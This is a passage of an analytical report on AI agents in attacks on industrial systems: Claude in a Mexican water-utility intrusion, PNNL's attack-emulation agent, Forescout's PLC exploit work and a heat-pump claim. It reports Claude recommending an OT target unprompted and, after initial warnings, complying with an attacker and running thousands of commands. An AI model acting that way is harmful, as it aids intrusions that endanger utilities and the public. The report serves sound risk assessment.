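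The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between control equipment and office computers. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, the attacker had not asked it to look for operational technology, but Claude recognised the gateway, rated it a high-value target and recommended trying to get in. It directed two rounds of automated password attempts, which all failed, and the attacker turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached a control system or could see any of the plant's operations.

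A planned attack on a process requires six skills. Claude showed part of one, recognising industrial devices, and failed at another, reaching the control network. Both belong to Stage 1 of the kill chain. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* argues that far more attackers know IT than OT. A model that points out industrial equipment could therefore lead some attackers who don't know OT to targets they would otherwise have missed.

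Claude's task was harder than a contest in that nobody had told it there was anything industrial to find. Everyone who enters the Dragos CTF knows that the files concern an industrial site and that each challenge has a flag. Claude also had no guarantee that it could get past the login page, and perhaps no password on its lists could have worked. Dragos' published summary does not mention any response from the utility's staff, so it is unclear whether defenders contributed to the failure.

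It is also hard to tell how much of the intrusion was Claude's own work, because the published accounts, like those of CAI's contest run, do not separate the agent's decisions from the person's. Dragos calls Claude the primary technical executor. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for use inside the victims' networks and kept revising it as results came in. Dragos estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days or weeks. But Gambit found that the attacker compromised several of the victims manually, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

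Dragos has not observed autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure in real attacks, and it describes the techniques in this attack as well known. The company sells the kind of industrial network monitoring that its report recommends, so its restraint about what the AI achieved makes the account more credible.

Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic later banned the accounts. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried Claude Code on tasks from the Dragos contest, it had refused even the forensic ones. The model versions may differ, but an evaluator who saw only those refusals could easily have underestimated what an attacker could get Claude to do.

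### A model water plant at a national laboratory

In summer 2025, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 for defensive purposes to re-create attacks on a model of a water-treatment plant. After an attack, other defenders usually receive a written description of it, and someone has to rebuild the attack before they can test whether their protections would stop it. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) says this usually takes weeks of work and tens of thousands of dollars. PNNL's agent, ALOHA, turns the description into a working attack and runs it in an isolated environment.

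Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes the target as both a high-fidelity simulation and a "cyber-physical model". The target is one of several platforms that PNNL operates for the US cybersecurity agency CISA. A PNNL (2024) feature about its training sessions shows a water-treatment model with two glass cylinders of water, so the target may have included a physical process. Neither Anthropic nor PNNL specifies which parts were real.

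The main result is that an attack with more than 100 steps took three hours instead of weeks, but the accounts differ on what the three hours covered. Anthropic applies the figure to reconstructing the attack, and PNNL applies it to defending the plant. SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* reports that ALOHA completed the attack sequences in that time. The "weeks" are PNNL's estimate of the usual effort, not the time a human team took on the same task. None of the three accounts gives the number of runs or the share that succeeded, or describes any effect on the water.

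Kristopher Willis, one of the researchers, also told SIGNAL Media that a person had taken 20 to 30 days to turn a ransomware group's leaked playbook of 30 to 40 pages into working techniques, while ALOHA took about an hour. This supports the claim that the agent saves a great deal of time, but the playbook concerned ransomware, not industrial equipment.

ALOHA had a lot of help. PNNL's researchers had built tools that made it easier for the model to act on a network, and the agent also worked with Caldera, an existing open-source program for emulating attackers. Most importantly, it started with a description of the attack, like a contestant who has the write-up before opening the challenge. That suits PNNL's purpose, since defenders want to repeat a known attack, but the experiment did not test whether Claude could devise an attack itself.

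The agent did have to adapt when parts of the plan failed. In one run, a prepared tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and Claude used a different known technique. Loc Truong, who leads the project, told SIGNAL Media that when a broken network connection prevented a download, the agent reached its objective without the file. Irregular had found that earlier models were bad at this kind of recovery.

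Both examples involve ordinary computers. Truong said the attack in that simulation gives a regular user the rights of a privileged one. The published details therefore show IT skills in an industrial setting, but give little evidence of whether Claude could control the treatment process.

PNNL also describes a cycle in which defenders strengthen the target after each attack and ALOHA tries again. Puzzle-board contests lack this cycle because their challenges stay the same however many teams solve them. But defenders who improve their protections between attacks are less of an obstacle than staff who intervene during one.

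### A physical controller

The security company Forescout tested whether Claude could adapt a working exploit for one WAGO PLC to a similar model. Forescout's researchers had written the original exploit themselves, and the original security advisory listed the second model as vulnerable to the same flaw. The researchers gave Claude Code the old exploit, the second model's firmware, analysis tools and access to a physical controller.

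The researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which first found a different possible flaw. They thought it might be previously unknown and set it aside. In a later session, the model misread the code and wrote an exploit that did not work. After more guidance, the model crashed the controller.

Running chosen code on the controller was much harder than crashing it. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, told it to ask for help when it was unsure about the firmware, and showed it where in the code the flaw took effect. They also helped it analyse other parts of the program. Claude then worked out why its attempts were failing. Once it had run harmless test code on the controller, it took 12 minutes to produce two versions that made the device send network messages.

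This final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time over several days and cost $535.74 in model fees, or about $63 an hour. That total excludes the earlier sessions, the researchers' time and the cost of the PLC. When the researchers asked Claude to extend the exploit so that they could control the device remotely, one of its trial programs permanently damaged the PLC.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and kept the PLC running. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI already makes such attacks easier for experts. It is stronger evidence that reverse engineering and exploit development, two common contest skills, can carry over to a commercial controller when an expert helps. Forescout did not report connecting the controller to an industrial process, so the experiment does not show an effect on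 one.

An agent that can break its target gains less from repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, destroys the device with probability *b*, and otherwise changes nothing. If the attempts are independent and the attacker has only one device, the chance of ever succeeding is:

*p* / (*p* + *b*)

In a contest where *b* is zero, an agent with a 10% chance per attempt will almost certainly succeed if it can keep trying. If each attempt also has a 5% chance of destroying the device, the agent's overall chance of success is two in three, however much time and money it has. The same formula applies if *b* is the chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out. An attacker can reduce the risk of breaking the device by practising on similar equipment first, as in Stage 2 of the kill chain.

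### The heat-pump claim

Alias Robotics claims that its tool CAI, running the company's alias0 model, found serious weaknesses in a manufacturer's heat pumps, which were accessible from the internet through the manufacturer's cloud service. According to the company's case study, CAI recovered login details that gave it access to the controls, and the exercise took 23 minutes and cost €4.85. No independent confirmation appears to be public.

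The company's accounts of CAI's autonomy conflict. In their paper on the Dragos contest, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that CAI showed it could manipulate heating settings "without human intervention". A caption in the same paper calls the assessment semi-autonomous. The case study does not describe what the people did, or explain why it gives 23 minutes for the exercise but under five minutes for a complete compromise.

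It also warns of equipment failure and even explosions, but these are the company's predictions of what an attacker could cause. If the claim is accurate, CAI gained access to the controls, but neither account reports that it changed a heat pump's operation or damaged one. Neither account mentions the protective devices that might have prevented an explosion.

The skills involved were web security and password recovery, both standard in general CTFs. NIST's broad definition of OT covers a heat pump, but getting into one this way takes little of the engineering knowledge that an attack on a chemical plant would need. Unlike in a contest, nobody had planted the weaknesses. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that they told the manufacturer and Spain's national cybersecurity institute in June 2025, and that weaknesses remained more than 120 days later. The case study nevertheless lists preventing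 physical damage across Europe among its results.

The table compares the conditions in the four cases.

| Case | Contest skills used | Was a solution certain to exist? | Defenders | Irreversible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey | Exploring a network, writing tools, password attacks | No | Response unclear | Possible, none reported |
| PNNL | Chaining known steps, recovering from errors | Probably, as the attack was already known | Strengthen the target between attacks | Little risk in an isolated environment |
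| Forescout | Reverse engineering, exploit development | Not certain, but the advisory listed the flaw | None mentioned | One PLC destroyed |
| Heat pumps, maker's claim | Web security, password recovery | No | None mentioned | Possible, none reported |

### AI-written scripts in attacks on US plants

Attackers also use AI without handing the attack to an agent. In August 2026, five US agencies warned that people were targeting Siemens PLCs in the United States with AI-generated scripts. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes scripts that are disguised as monitoring software and can read and change data on poorly protected controllers. The models at risk include controllers designed for safety functions.

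The agencies believe the attackers are studying their targets, testing their techniques on particular PLC models, and preparing to disrupt operations later. This is preparation for Stage 2, which neither the Monterrey attacker nor Claude reached. But the advisory describes people using AI to write software, with no suggestion that an agent chose the targets or worked through an attack alone. The agencies also say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time required, but they don't give a measurement.

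Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) gives a plausible reason for this reduction. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks said that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before targeting it. A language model can supply some of that knowledge. Contest scores may be informative here, since an agent that can interpret an unfamiliar protocol in a traffic recording could also help someone write a script for it.

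Axios reports that hackers also changed the water pressure in some US towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. It describes the disruption so far as limited. The Siemens warning concerned a type of device that had played a key role in those attacks. This connection does not establish that an AI-written script caused any of the pressure changes.

### What a working site adds

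A plant may have several protections against a harmful command, even if an attacker can send it. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Oldsmar* (2025) describes a February 2021 incident at a Florida water plant, which it attributes to an intruder. Someone used the operator screen to raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, which controls acidity, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million.

The plant had redundant safeguards and alarms to alert its staff, whoever made the change. Officials estimated that the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water. PLCBench, by comparison, counted an attack as successful if the agent maintained its objective for 30 seconds. At a plant like Oldsmar, an attacker might have to keep a false setting in place for a day while staff checked the screens, tested the water and changed shifts.

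This delay depends on the plant and the chemical. Some controls in Krotofil and colleagues' simulated chemical plant could push the process to a limit within minutes. An agent therefore has to learn how quickly its target responds and what else might respond first. None of the four cases tested whether an agent could learn this at a working site.

Live conditions can also work against the defender. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Axios that infrastructure operators still struggle with exposed equipment, difficult patching and "systems that cannot simply be switched off". A competition organiser can close a compromised challenge and restore it from a copy, but a water utility has to keep supplying water while its staff find out what the intruder changed. An attack that would be easy to reverse in a simulation may therefore cause trouble for days at a real utility.

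### How representative the cases are

Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and nobody knows how many attempts they came from. The Monterrey intrusion became public because Gambit recovered the attacker's material. An attacker who left less behind might have gone unnoticed, whether the AI succeeded or failed. Companies and laboratories also choose which of their experiments to publish. Alias Robotics sells the product in its case study, and Anthropic's article promotes its model and its partnership with PNNL. Forescout sells security products too, but it published an expensive result with a broken controller, which suggests that it did not report only successes.

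The cases mostly show what people and AI can do together, because the Monterrey attacker, PNNL's tool builders and Forescout's researchers all contributed skills or decisions. Contest teams increasingly work with AI too. Willis, who competed in the finals of DEF CON's main CTF, said every team there used AI to assist its attacks.

The agents also ran on different models. CAI ran mainly on alias1 in the Dragos contest but on alias0 against the heat pumps. PNNL used Claude Sonnet 4, and Forescout used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Cybersecurity Dive identifies the GPT model at Monterrey as GPT-4.1, but Dragos' summary does not give the version of Claude that did most of the work. By October 2026, developers had released stronger models than any of these, so the failures may understate what current agents can do.

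CAI is the only agent with both a published ranking in an industrial contest and a claimed success against commercial equipment. These two results do not test whether contest scores predict success in real attacks, because the model changed between them, the company reported both itself, and the heat-pump assessment came before the contest.
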